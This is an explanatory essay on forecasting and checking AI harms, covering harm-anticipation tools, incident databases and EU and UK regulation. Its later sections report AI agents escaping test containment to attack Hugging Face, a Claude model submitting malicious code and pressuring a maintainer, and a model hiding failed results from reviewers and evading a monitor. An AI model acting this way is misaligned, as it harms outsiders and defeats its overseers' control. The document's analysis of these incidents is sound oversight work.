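Many people who build AI products never do an exercise like this. In *FARSIGHT*, Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) consulted ten people who wrote instructions for AI applications. None of the six without expertise in responsible AI usually thought about harms while doing so. Their tool, Farsight, alerts people to possible harms as they work. It finds news reports of AI incidents that resemble the application, and a language model suggests possible uses, affected people and harms, which the user can edit. After using the tool, the 42 participants in a study were better at identifying potential harms on their own. They found it more useful and easier to use than existing resources, and their comments suggest it directed their attention to the product's users and to harms beyond the immediate ones.

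RiskLens makes more systematic use of past incidents. Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026), in *RiskLens*, collected 2,034 incidents and 10,443 AI products, and trained a program to pick the incidents most relevant to each product. Its relevance score is

σ(β₁m₁ + … + β₈m₈ + β_text × s + b),

where σ is the S-shaped curve from educational testing. Each m is 1 if the product and the incident share a particular feature, such as the same group of users, and 0 if they don't. The similarity of their written descriptions is s, and the program learns the weights β and the constant b. An incident with a talking toy could therefore be relevant to a homework app because children use both.

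A language model rated these recommendations above those of a generic alternative in 86.2% of comparisons. Another language model had supplied the relevance scores used in training, so the result partly reflects agreement between two models, although the researchers also checked a sample against human judgements. Twenty-one people who tried RiskLens considered a wider range of risks and used past incidents to justify their views. They also suggested features the designers had missed, including existing safeguards and vulnerable groups. But a tool that starts from past incidents is best at finding similar harms.

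*Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks* (Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia, 2026) uses language models to play the stakeholders and look for less familiar harms. Each simulated stakeholder suggests others whom the AI system affects, and the program adds them to the group. The program then arranges the agents in clusters with a few links between clusters, and the agents pass risks along the links and build on each other's ideas. It ranks each risk by the total "betweenness" score of the agents that raised it. Betweenness measures how often a stakeholder lies on the shortest path between two others, so the ranking favours risks raised by stakeholders who connect separate groups, such as a parent who deals with both a child and a school.

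The researchers tested the resulting list with 40 young chatbot users, mostly from non-Western backgrounds, in 11 teams. Before doing the Futures Wheel exercise, five teams read AI practitioners' list of risks and six read an equally long list from the agents. The teams with the agents' list named an average of 21.1 risks, compared with 15.6 for the others. Both groups averaged 5.2 direct effects, so the whole difference was in indirect effects. With so few teams, one or two talkative groups could account for much of the difference. Every team read a list first, so the agents' list may have broadened people's thinking or the practitioners' list may have narrowed it.

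In a separate comparison, language models produced matches for only 108 of the 244 risks that practitioners had named in earlier workshops. This is a good reason not to replace people with agents. Zhou and colleagues themselves warn developers not to give regulators the agents' output as a substitute for evidence from real stakeholders.

### What different people notice

In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) found that people were widely aware of failures that show up in a chatbot's answers, such as invented facts, but often unaware of problems that begin earlier, such as a developer collecting data improperly. The researchers gave 960 people in the United States scenarios about a fictional chatbot. The 24 scenarios covered 12 kinds of failure. In one, the user asks for nut-free recipes for a friend with an allergy.

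Eight experts checked which failure each scenario illustrated, but they didn't take the survey, so the study can't show whether experts would have noticed more. Lay people don't reliably notice the risks closest to them. Li and colleagues cite research on image generators in which people knew about the threat to jobs but overlooked their own legal risk from infringing copyright.

The Futures Wheel study by Fröhling and colleagues compares lay people and experts directly. Lay people raised more emotionally charged concerns. Experts named fewer risks than the agents did, but the raters considered the experts' risks more likely. The raters were also specialists, so they may have shared the experts' assumptions about what is likely. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge in their Delphi study that expertise in AI risk does not guarantee accurate forecasting.

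There is much less evidence about affected people, because researchers often recruit whoever is available online. In the *AHA!* study, only 15% of the workers who answered the question believed an AI system had ever harmed them. People who have been wrongly refused a loan may know things that people imagining it don't, such as how long the appeal took or which bills went unpaid in the meantime. The young chatbot users in Zhou and colleagues' study were closer to the harm in question, and 13 of the 40 reported that some technology had harmed them. But the researchers didn't include especially vulnerable users, or the clinicians and social workers who might treat them.

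Lay people tend to miss risks from parts of a system they can't see, so organisers could explain how developers built it and where its data came from before asking what might go wrong. They could then ask affected people what a failure would do to their lives, and ask specialists whether the system could fail that way.

### Did the harms happen?

These studies count the harms people name, sort them into categories or ask others to rate them. None reports checking later which harms had occurred. *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025) states explicitly that it measured how many categories of harm participants named after reading AI-generated stories, not whether their answers were correct or serious. This is a reasonable way to study imagination before a product exists, but someone who knew nothing about the product could score very well by naming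 one harm from every category in a textbook.

Novelty ratings have a similar weakness. One simulated parent in the network study suggested that relying too heavily on a companion chatbot could hold back a user's social life. The idea received the top novelty score, although research on technology and loneliness had already described that kind of harm.

Tang and colleagues came closest to testing this over time. They built their program on products and incidents up to October 2024, then tried it on products from the next 20 months. A language model rated its recommendations higher in 85.3% of comparisons. This shows that the program still found relevant-looking incidents for new products, but not that those products went on to cause similar harms. The researchers also had 1,688 newly documented incidents from the later period, which they could have used to check whether the program's earlier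 warnings about the older products came true.

Checking a group's predictions against later events would require two measures. Recall is the share of the harms that occurred that someone had foreseen, and precision is the share of foreseen harms that occurred. If a group lists 40 harms and ten harms occur over the next three years, eight of them on the list, its recall is 80% and its precision is 20%. For an early warning exercise, low precision may be acceptable if investigating a false alarm takes little effort, but low recall means the group missed dangers it was supposed to find.

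Even these figures would need careful interpretation, because a harm may fail to occur because someone heeded the warning, and some harms occur without anyone reporting them. The fairest test would compare lists from lay people, affected people, experts and language models against the same later events, using judges who didn't know who had written each list. Researchers could start with the scenarios about AI and the news in *Anticipating Impacts*, which are now at least three years old. Much of what they describe has had time to happen.

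### Vague stories and borrowed ideas

A vague prediction is too easily confirmed, because almost any bad news about AI could count as a case of "AI erodes trust". Organisers can ask participants to specify who is harmed, what the system does and how it leads to the harm. But details make a story more vivid and convincing while making it less probable, because two events are never more likely to happen together than either is to happen at all. In the study by Barnett and colleagues, raters gave GPT-4's stories an average plausibility score of 3.94 out of 5, which means they thought the events could well happen, not that they were likely.

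Careless answers are another problem, especially online. Buçinca and colleagues rejected and replaced about 40% of the responses to each task because workers had written gibberish, answered in under five seconds or failed a simple attention check.

Language models can keep returning to the same few ideas. When Barnett and colleagues asked GPT-4 for ten stories about AI news harming people's well-being, nine involved mental harm and none involved physical harm. They got a wider range only by giving it the 50 specific harms from people's own scenarios. Even then, GPT-4 couldn't produce usable stories about discrimination, perhaps because of a content filter. A developer who relied on the model alone might never have noticed the omission. Newer models may do better. Organisers can check by asking for many stories and noting which kinds of harm are missing.

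A narrow list can then narrow what people think of. In the network study, teams that started with the practitioners' list named more privacy and security risks than the other teams, but no failures of the AI system's own safety. So people can narrow each other's thinking even without a model. A sensible precaution is to have participants write down their own ideas separately before they see anyone else's. Govers and colleagues recommend that AI offer hints rather than finished answers at this early stage, and only when a group is stuck. It can do more later, when the group is sorting its ideas. Keeping participants' original lists also lets organisers see what the model added and whether people dropped good ideas after reading its suggestions.

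### From a described harm to a test

Testers could, for example, turn the simulated parent's worry about companion chatbots into something measurable. They would start by making it specific: a 15-year-old who talks to a companion chatbot every evening sees her friends less because the chatbot discourages her from going out, and after three months she is lonelier than she would otherwise have been. This contains claims about what the chatbot does, what the teenager does and how she feels, and each needs its own measurement.

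The chatbot's behaviour is the easiest to test. For a propensity evaluation, testers could write 200 conversations in which a simulated teenager mentions an invitation from a friend. Each conversation should include several weeks of earlier messages, since the behaviour might appear only after the chatbot and the user have some history. People who don't know which version of the chatbot wrote the replies then mark each one as encouraging, neutral or discouraging. If 12 of the 200 replies are discouraging, the rate is 6%, with a 95% range of about 3.5% to 10%.

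Teenagers can greatly improve this test. They might explain that a chatbot's "I miss you" message in the middle of a party has the same effect as telling someone to stay at home. The testers would then also have to count the messages the chatbot sends while its user is out.

Measuring a companion chatbot's effect on teenagers requires a randomised trial, because lonely teenagers may be more likely to use one. Randomly giving teenagers a product that researchers suspect is harmful would be unethical. But if existing users and their parents consent, researchers could randomly switch half of the users to a version designed to support their friendships. They would record the hours each teenager spends with friends and give everyone a loneliness questionnaire at the start and after three months.

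The effect of the usual version, compared with the new one, is

(U₁ − U₀) − (N₁ − N₀),

where U and N are the average loneliness scores for the usual and new versions, and 0 and 1 mark the start and end of the trial. If loneliness on a 100-point scale rises from 40 to 46 with the usual version and from 40 to 42 with the new one, the difference is 4 points. This would show that the design matters, but not whether teenagers would be better off with no chatbot at all.

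The trial has to be large enough to detect the harm. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d points at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about 15.7 × (s/d)² people, where s is the standard deviation, a measure of how much scores vary between people. If s is 16 and d is 4, each group needs about 250 teenagers. But if the usual version makes one teenager in ten lonelier by 20 points and doesn't affect the rest, the average difference is only 2 points, and each group needs about 1,000. Researchers who expect this should decide beforehand to look separately at the teenagers most at risk, such as those who were already lonely.

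The developer should also decide in advance what results would lead it to act. It might block any update that discourages users from seeing friends in more than 2% of test conversations, and redesign the product if the trial finds a difference of 3 points or more. The conversation test takes days, so the developer can repeat it for every update and use it as a leading indicator of loneliness. The trial takes months, but it shows whether versions with more discouraging replies leave teenagers lonelier. If they don't, the testers are measuring the wrong behaviour.

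After release, the developer can sort complaints using categories like those in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which analyzed 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI harmed or endangered someone under 18 and included a category for manipulation and dependency. Agreement between the people who assigned incidents to categories of harm was 0.73, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so a developer could use similar categories to follow broad trends but not small changes. Complaints and news reports will probably miss most cases of manipulation and dependency, because a teenager may gradually stop seeing her friends without any single event that someone would think to report.

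## Incidents as a check on earlier warnings

Researchers rarely check whether predicted harms later happened. An incident makes this possible, because anyone can search earlier tests, forecasts and complaints for signs of it. By December 2026 there was enough evidence to do this for AI-assisted cyberattacks, AI agents that attacked outside organisations during tests, and companion chatbots that teenagers use.

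### Four outcomes of a warning

| | The harm occurred | The harm did not occur |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gave a warning | Warned and occurred | False alarm, or a harm that the warning prevented |
| Nobody gave a warning | Missed | Correctly quiet |

Cases where a model raised no concern and did no damage are probably the most common and the hardest to count, because nobody writes reports on them. Without that count, nobody can calculate what share of harmless models prompted a warning.

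A warning that leads to a good safeguard can look the same as a false alarm, because no incident follows in either case. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the largest version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive text. It released the model that November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. This may be because the fear was exaggerated or because the delay gave other people time to prepare.

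This ambiguity can make testers look less accurate than they are. In a hypothetical example, testers give 100 warnings, harm would follow in 60 cases if nobody acted, and safeguards prevent 40 of those 60 harms. The record then shows 20 harms and 80 apparent false alarms, although only 40 of the alarms were false. If p is the share of warnings that are right and e is the share of those harms that safeguards prevent, the apparent precision of the warnings is p(1 − e), which is 20% here and falls as safeguards improve. Safeguards also lower apparent recall. If another 20 harms occur without warning, the testers foresaw 60 of 80 harms, but the record shows only 20 of 40.

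Investigators can separate prevented harms from false alarms by looking at places where nobody acted on the warning. If a government warns about a software flaw and intruders then break into only the firms that ignored the advice, the warning probably protected the others. Blocked attacks and near misses are also evidence that the danger was real.

### AI-assisted cyberattacks

On 7 May 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, published a forecast specific enough to check, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*. It uses the government's standard probability scale, on which "almost certain" means at least 95% and "unlikely" means roughly 25% to 35%. The NCSC judged that AI would almost certainly make attacks more frequent and more intense, mostly by improving familiar methods. It thought AI tools were highly likely to give more states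 and criminals the means to break into networks, but that fully automated, advanced attacks were unlikely by 2027.

The table sets this forecast and later warnings beside what officials said about attacks.

| Date | Tests and official advice | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | NCSC forecasts more frequent attacks | |
| October 2025 | | NCSC has yet to face an attack initiated by AI |
| May 2026 | AI Security Institute reports rapid growth in models' hacking ability | |
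| June 2026 | Five Eyes intelligence alliance expects AI to transform hacking within months | |
| September 2026 | | AI-assisted attacks start to rise, as NCSC later reports |
| 3 November 2026 | NCSC warns of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents | Officials have not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation |
| 24 November 2026 | NCSC advises on defending against AI agents | NCSC reports a "marked rise" since September |
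| 26 November 2026 | | Attack on the Department for Work and Pensions |
| 1 December 2026 | Institute reports that two models solved its hardest range | |

The forecast of more frequent attacks came true, and it gave useful notice because the rise began about 16 months after the forecast. *Cyber-attacks rise by 50% in past year, UK security agency says* reports that, as of October 2025, the agency had still not faced an attack initiated by AI.

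The agency's later warning was less timely than it looked. On 3 November, when it warned of an unprecedented rise, officials were pointing to the growing number of software flaws that suppliers were finding and fixing, as Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. They hadn't yet seen attackers exploit more of those flaws. Three weeks later the agency dated the rise in AI-assisted attacks to September. The two statements concern slightly different things, but they suggest that officials took weeks to recognise a change that had already started. A leading indicator is much less useful if the count of actual attacks lags this far behind, because nobody can tell whether the warning is early or late.

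Capability tests had suggested a similar risk, but the attacks didn't depend on the most advanced abilities on the institute's scale. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports the NCSC's finding that attackers were exploiting familiar kinds of weakness. They were using AI agent software that security professionals had designed to test their own defences, and running it on cheap downloadable models or on illegally resold access to closed ones. The software searched exhaustively, learned from its failures and cost little. The cost of a simple attack and the ability of downloadable models would therefore have been better early signs than whether the best closed model could complete the hardest range. The institute's result of 1 December came too late to be a warning of the November attacks, but it may be a warning of later ones.

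The forecast that full automation was unlikely is harder to score. In July 2026 the AI platform Hugging Face reported that an autonomous agent had carried out an entire attack on it. The agent came from a developer's test, not from criminals, and people can disagree about whether the attack was "advanced". An event with a probability of 25% to 35% should happen about three times in ten, so one occurrence doesn't discredit the forecast. But a company that read "unlikely" as "not before 2027" would have been unprepared.

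The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays pensions and benefits to millions of people, shows how uncertain the evidence about an incident can be. Staff detected the attack on Thursday 26 November and took services offline. Pylas's *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack* (2026) reported that the department confirmed on Saturday that the attack was deliberate but disclosed nothing about its source. On Monday the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, first told a parliamentary committee that the attack's speed and nature indicated AI tools, and then said "we are confirming that it was an AI-enabled attack". His office said only that the evidence suggested this. Martin's *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (2026) notes that the government has not named a suspect or the agency that made the assessment,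 and that Burnham has ordered an investigation. Canada's government made a similar statement about its own networks that day. KBY Technologies' *DWP and Canada AI-Enabled Cyber Attacks* (2026) points out that neither government has shown its evidence.

Speed alone is moderate evidence that an attack used AI. If half of such attacks used AI, and AI-assisted attacks were three times as likely as others to look this fast, the speed would raise the probability of AI involvement from 50% to 75%. That is enough to justify an investigation, but not to record the attack as a confirmed success for the forecast.

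The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Burnham also said November had brought more AI-assisted attacks than the previous six months combined. That would make November's count more than six times the monthly average for that period. Some of the increase may reflect investigators learning to recognise the new tools after missing earlier attacks, so the direction of the trend is more trustworthy than its size.

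The NCSC thinks standard good practice can prevent nearly everything it has seen. The Record reported that earlier in 2026 the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, urged organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of urgent software updates. Comparing organisations that followed this advice with similar ones that didn't would show how many attacks it prevented.

### Tests that harmed outsiders

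Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed on 16 July 2026 that it had detected a serious breach. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reports that OpenAI revealed five days later that its models were responsible. The models had left the environment in which OpenAI was evaluating their hacking ability. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* reports that about 1,200 agents were involved, 700 of which took part in the attack. An internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release played the largest part, alongside agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, which went on sale on 9 July while the incident was under way. The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI did not notice it for days.

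Several people had given general warnings. Barnett and Thiergart argued in 2024 that a model might cause harm during internal use, before any pre-release test. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts appointed by the General Assembly, wrote in its preliminary report that there were "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions". The news outlet Rudaw covered that report before anyone disclosed the breach. But neither Barnett and Thiergart nor the panel told OpenAI to stop a particular test in July.

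OpenAI already had a more specific warning. In May 2026, its agents had flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. The incident became public only after the Hugging Face breach. If outside experts had known about it in May, they could have asked then, two months before the larger attack, how OpenAI was containing its agents. The breach counts as "warned and occurred" if a general warning is enough, but as "missed" if the warning has to identify a system and a time. The stricter standard is more useful because people need a specific warning to know what to do.

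The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* matches the agents' behaviour to its list of indicators for loss of control, such as acquiring resources without permission. The match suggests that the list describes a real kind of failure. But signs are easy to find after the event, so to show that the indicators give early warning, someone would have to measure them before an incident and count how often they appear when nothing goes wrong.

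The UN panel made the breach the subject of its first thematic brief, published on 21 September. According to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), a real system had combined a goal its developers did not want, the ability to pursue that goal, and an environment that allowed it. The panel's immediate lesson is that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. It is more concerned that current training methods can produce agents that adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not treat the uncertainty as reassuring.

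Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the panel treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery and neglected companies' ordinary legal liability. They are right that better containment would have protected Hugging Face whatever goals the agents had. But containment is enough only while models can't get around it, and the panel's long-term worry is that they will be able to.

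An incident at the UK AI Security Institute in the same month bears on this dispute. During a test with internet access on and cyber safeguards off, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says that no harm resulted, which makes this a near miss. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes replays of the scenario. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person didn't reduce the rate of attacks, although the model often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. So the attacks probably didn't result only from a failure to understand that the target was real, unless the model disbelieved what the researchers told it. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays but said more often that they were being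 tested, so they may be safer or may only be better at recognising a test.

Two organisations with different models and set-ups thus had similar accidents within weeks of each other. Anthropic also disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during the company's own testing and attacked three organisations. One company's carelessness therefore does not fully explain these accidents, though in every case the testers had left the models some way to reach the outside world.

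Capability evaluations carry this danger because the choices that improve their warnings also make an accident worse. Testers switch off safeguards to see a model's full ability, give it a large computing budget, and sometimes connect it to real services to make the test realistic. Developers use alert thresholds mainly to decide how to protect a model after release, but they could also use them to decide how to test it. For example, once a model can complete several steps of a practice attack, testers might run the model only on physically isolated machines, with someone watching who can stop it.

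### Companion chatbots and young users

Users of companion chatbots described harm years before anyone published a systematic test of the chatbots' safety for teenagers. Between 2017 and 2021, users of the chatbot Replika wrote on Reddit about distress and dependence. *Too human and not human enough* (Laestadius et al., 2022) analysed 582 of these posts and found that some users felt responsible for the chatbot's emotional needs and continued the relationship even when it hurt them.

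In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika's developer to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. The authority noted that the app had no real age check and pointed to app store reviews in which users had complained about sexual content.

In February 2024 a 14-year-old boy in Florida died by suicide after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. His mother sued the company that October, alleging that its product had contributed to his death, and the company announced new protections for minors the same day. Parents in Texas sued the company in December. In April 2025 the nonprofit Common Sense Media published tests in which researchers posed as teenagers on Character.AI, Replika and Nomi, and concluded that nobody under 18 should use such AI companions. In October 2025 Character.AI announced that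 it would end open-ended chats for under-18s.

Users raised the alarm first, followed by researchers who read their posts. The tests were published last, 14 months after the boy's death. The early evidence was limited because most of it concerned a different product, and Reddit posts can't show how common a problem is or how many of the writers were children. A lawsuit's allegations also don't establish what caused a death. But the early complaints described a dependence that testers could have looked for in 2022 with only a few hundred simulated conversations. Testers had planned for cyberattacks from the start, but they missed this harm because they weren't looking for it.

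User complaints led to research and one national order, but Character.AI made its main changes after families sued. A developer required to review complaints regularly and turn recurring ones into tests might have found the problem before a family had reason to sue.

### What incident databases add and miss

An incident database collects events from many companies and countries, so people can notice patterns that a single developer would miss. It also supplies tools such as RiskLens with past incidents. But a database is a poor way to measure how often AI causes harm, as the entries on the Hugging Face breach in the OECD's incident monitor show.

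The monitor has at least three entries for this breach. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) is dated 21 July, and *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026) followed four days later. In August, *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026) combined the breach with incidents involving Meta and Anthropic. Anyone counting entries would count the breach three times and might count the Anthropic incident as part of it.

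An AI system writes the summaries, and the classification is also open to question. The July entry lists the breach as a disruption of critical infrastructure, but LawAI, a legal research organisation, says Hugging Face isn't critical infrastructure under EU law. The label is harmless in a news summary, but it would matter if a regulator used the database to decide which incidents required action.

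Databases that rely on news reports also miss whatever companies keep private, as OpenAI at first did with the RubyGems incident. These databases tend to leave out gradual harms, such as dependence on a chatbot, and near misses, which rarely make the news. A rise in monthly entries can reflect more harm, more journalists or more duplicates. For these reasons, governments have begun to require developers to report incidents themselves.

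### What developers have to report

By July 2025 only China and the EU had adopted reporting duties for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Under the EU AI Act, developers of the most powerful models must report "serious incidents" without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four results:

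- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Lawmakers wrote this definition for finished AI products and didn't adapt it when they added rules for the models behind them. LawAI finds that the Hugging Face breach barely fits the definition. The only harm it covers that the breach plausibly caused is harm to property, and "property" here appears to mean physical objects. On a literal reading, a developer whose models hacked another company might not have had to report it.

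The Commission has tried to fill this gap with guidelines that cover serious cybersecurity breaches, and the code of practice that OpenAI signed has similar wording, but neither binds companies or courts. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach but not the RubyGems incident, and it hasn't said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

The Act also applies mainly to models on the EU market. The public release of GPT-5.6 Sol helped bring the Hugging Face breach under the rules, but an identical breach by unreleased models alone might fall outside them. It is also unclear whether developers must report near misses, such as the accident at the UK institute. LawAI argues that they should report those that show a model has become materially more dangerous. It also suggests being more lenient with companies that report openly, as aviation regulators are, because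 a company that expects punishment has a reason to describe an incident as minor.

Harms that build up slowly are harder to report as incidents. The Tech Policy Press article *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multiagent AI Incidents* criticises the European Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents for assuming that one system fails once and causes one harm. Several AI systems can together cause a serious harm through many small failures. Dependence on a chatbot is also hard to report because it develops gradually, without a single clear failure.

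California's law is stricter in some respects about what counts, requiring developers to report the theft of a powerful model or a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. The state's governor has asked officials to recommend a broader definition. LawAI proposes that developers report certain observable events, such as a cyberattack by a model acting on its own, whether or not harm follows. This would warn regulators while harm could still be prevented. In the US Congress, the proposed FRONTIER Act would require reports within 72 hours, and three of its four triggers require no harm, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. A short deadline helps only once a company knows what has happened. OpenAI took days to notice the July attack, so LawAI's proposal to require good detection may matter as much as the deadline.

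### The Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, and the summer's incidents were their first serious test. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had both handed over documents voluntarily, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. They give the Commission a chance to learn about containment before an incident as well as after it.

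By 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

Both companies may be able to argue that the Act doesn't apply, because it exempts research, testing and development on models that are not yet on the market. The exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions, but MLex (2026) notes that it is unclear how this applies when a model escapes a test its developer meant to contain. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the Commission loses that argument, European regulators would depend on developers to voluntarily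 report accidents with unreleased models, including those too dangerous to sell.

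## How a warning leads to regulatory action

Regulators can sometimes act on a warning before a developer reports an accident. Under the EU AI Act, independent scientists can warn the European Commission about a model before it harms anyone, and the Commission can then use its legal powers to investigate. In the UK, government researchers test new models and can warn the Prime Minister directly. But the UK has no law written for the most advanced AI, so acting on their warning depends largely on companies' cooperation.

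### The EU's qualified alert

The AI Act provides for a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts to advise the AI Office. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), members serve two-year terms and can't have conflicts of interest involving AI developers. Companies and civil society groups give advice through a separate Advisory Forum. The Commission appointed the first 60 experts on 1 June 2026, two months before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers.

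A qualified alert is the panel's formal warning to the AI Office. The European Commission's *Article 90* allows the panel to issue one if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" across the EU, or that it meets the Act's conditions for "systemic risk", which bring extra duties for the developer. The law presumes that a model meets these conditions if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Commission can also classify a smaller model as posing systemic risk if it has equivalent capabilities or impact, which is useful when a new training method produces a powerful model with less computing.

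"Reason to suspect" is a low standard of proof, and the panel can meet it before anyone has been harmed. "Concrete" is a stricter requirement. A general worry that AI agents might disobey instructions probably wouldn't qualify, but evidence that a particular model can break out of its test environment might. The panel must give its reasons, describe the relevant facts and name a contact at the developer. It can include information it has gathered itself, and a simple majority of its members must approve the alert.

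Suppose some panel members suspect that a new model can carry out cyberattacks that its developer says it cannot. If a third of the panel agrees, the member handling the case can ask the Commission to demand the developer's test records. The member must show that the records are necessary and that demanding them is proportionate, and the AI Office can refuse the request. If the records support the suspicion, the panel can vote to issue an alert. The AI Office may then inform the AI Board, which represents the member states, and demand more documents, test the model or ask the developer to reduce the risk. In serious cases it can ask the developer to restrict or withdraw the model, and the Commission can fine a developer that refuses.

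An alert allows the Commission to do all this but doesn't require it to, and Article 90 sets no deadline for a decision. The AI Office can also investigate without an alert. An alert therefore matters mainly because it puts a reasoned warning from independent scientists on record, which makes inaction harder to defend.

The panel appears not to have issued any alert by early December 2026. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes the panel's work up to 23 November and mentions none, though there may have been a confidential one. The panel had yet to show that it could prompt a new investigation, but it had helped with one already under way by contributing questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic. These covered every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected and what the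 companies had changed since. At the November meeting, members were still discussing the scope of their first work on cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control.

### The letter to the Prime Minister

The UK's most prominent warning of 2026 took a less formal route. On Sunday 29 November, the AI Security Institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote a four-page letter to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham. Burnham had been talking to the institute in the preceding days and had spoken to leaders of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on the Saturday. On Monday he read out the letter's conclusion to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the Prime Minister. At his request, the institute published the letter that afternoon as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

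The letter was about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems would build their own successors without human involvement. De Zoete and Burnikell thought this had come much closer in recent months, because companies already use AI for a large share of their research. For example, they said that AI led 26% of Anthropic's research and development in August, up from under 1% in February (Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). They also said that for each day an OpenAI researcher works, AI agents under that researcher's direction do almost six eight-hour days of work, up from half a day at the start of the year (ai-monitor, 2026, *#waskannschonpassieren*).

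The directors also had evidence that oversight was weakening. About 30,000 agents work at once on Anthropic's internal platform. An automated monitor flagged about 100,000 records of agents' work, but people read only about 50. When the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the model suspected it was being tested in 85% of runs. It also hid failed results from reviewers. When it checked another model's behaviour, it missed 19% of known safety violations, and 51% when it could read the other model's reasoning. This last result is especially worrying because developers often rely on written reasoning to catch misbehaviour, and here the reasoning seems to have misled the checker.

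De Zoete and Burnikell wrote that they "believe, though remain highly uncertain" that AI's capabilities could, on the current course, advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also wrote that there was no reliable evidence that existing safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

The figures on research agents show that companies are handing over a lot of work, and the tests of GPT-6.2 Astra show that current oversight is unreliable. It is less clear how much faster AI will improve as a result. According to ai-monitor, METR estimates that models are improving about twice as fast as before because of AI's contribution. But in October, Google DeepMind had found no significant acceleration of its own research. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published the same day as the letter, notes that people still set research priorities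 and judge results, and that progress could slow down as well as speed up. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, likewise finds good evidence of rapid automation but says much less is understood about how far it will accelerate progress or what risks it will create.

"Highly uncertain" doesn't mean "unlikely". Someone could be highly uncertain and still think the chance of losing control is 10% or 50%, and these would justify very different policies. The NCSC's forecasts avoid this problem by using a probability scale.

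Ministers had already heard a milder version of the warning. On 7 September, the minister for AI told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026) that AI could seriously threaten public safety if its capabilities outpaced the techniques for controlling it. He relied mainly on security guidance and new spending, including £115 million for AI biosecurity and for a team to respond to incidents involving AI agents. He reasoned that existing good practice would almost certainly have prevented the summer's accidents. The November letter went further because it said the current course might lead to the situation Narayan had described only as a possibility.

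Burnham's response was mostly about international agreement. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four principles that he wants other countries to accept:

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts can check how developers manage the risks
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

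He wants the G20 group of large economies to adopt these as a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and asked the institute to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami in mid-December. The Budget had already set aside another £500 million for AI testing and cyber defence. The government promised to pass its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours.

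The announcement didn't include a legal power to test a model or stop its release. Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help. He acknowledged that the world couldn't wait for the G20 leaders' summit in November 2027, according to The Straits Times.

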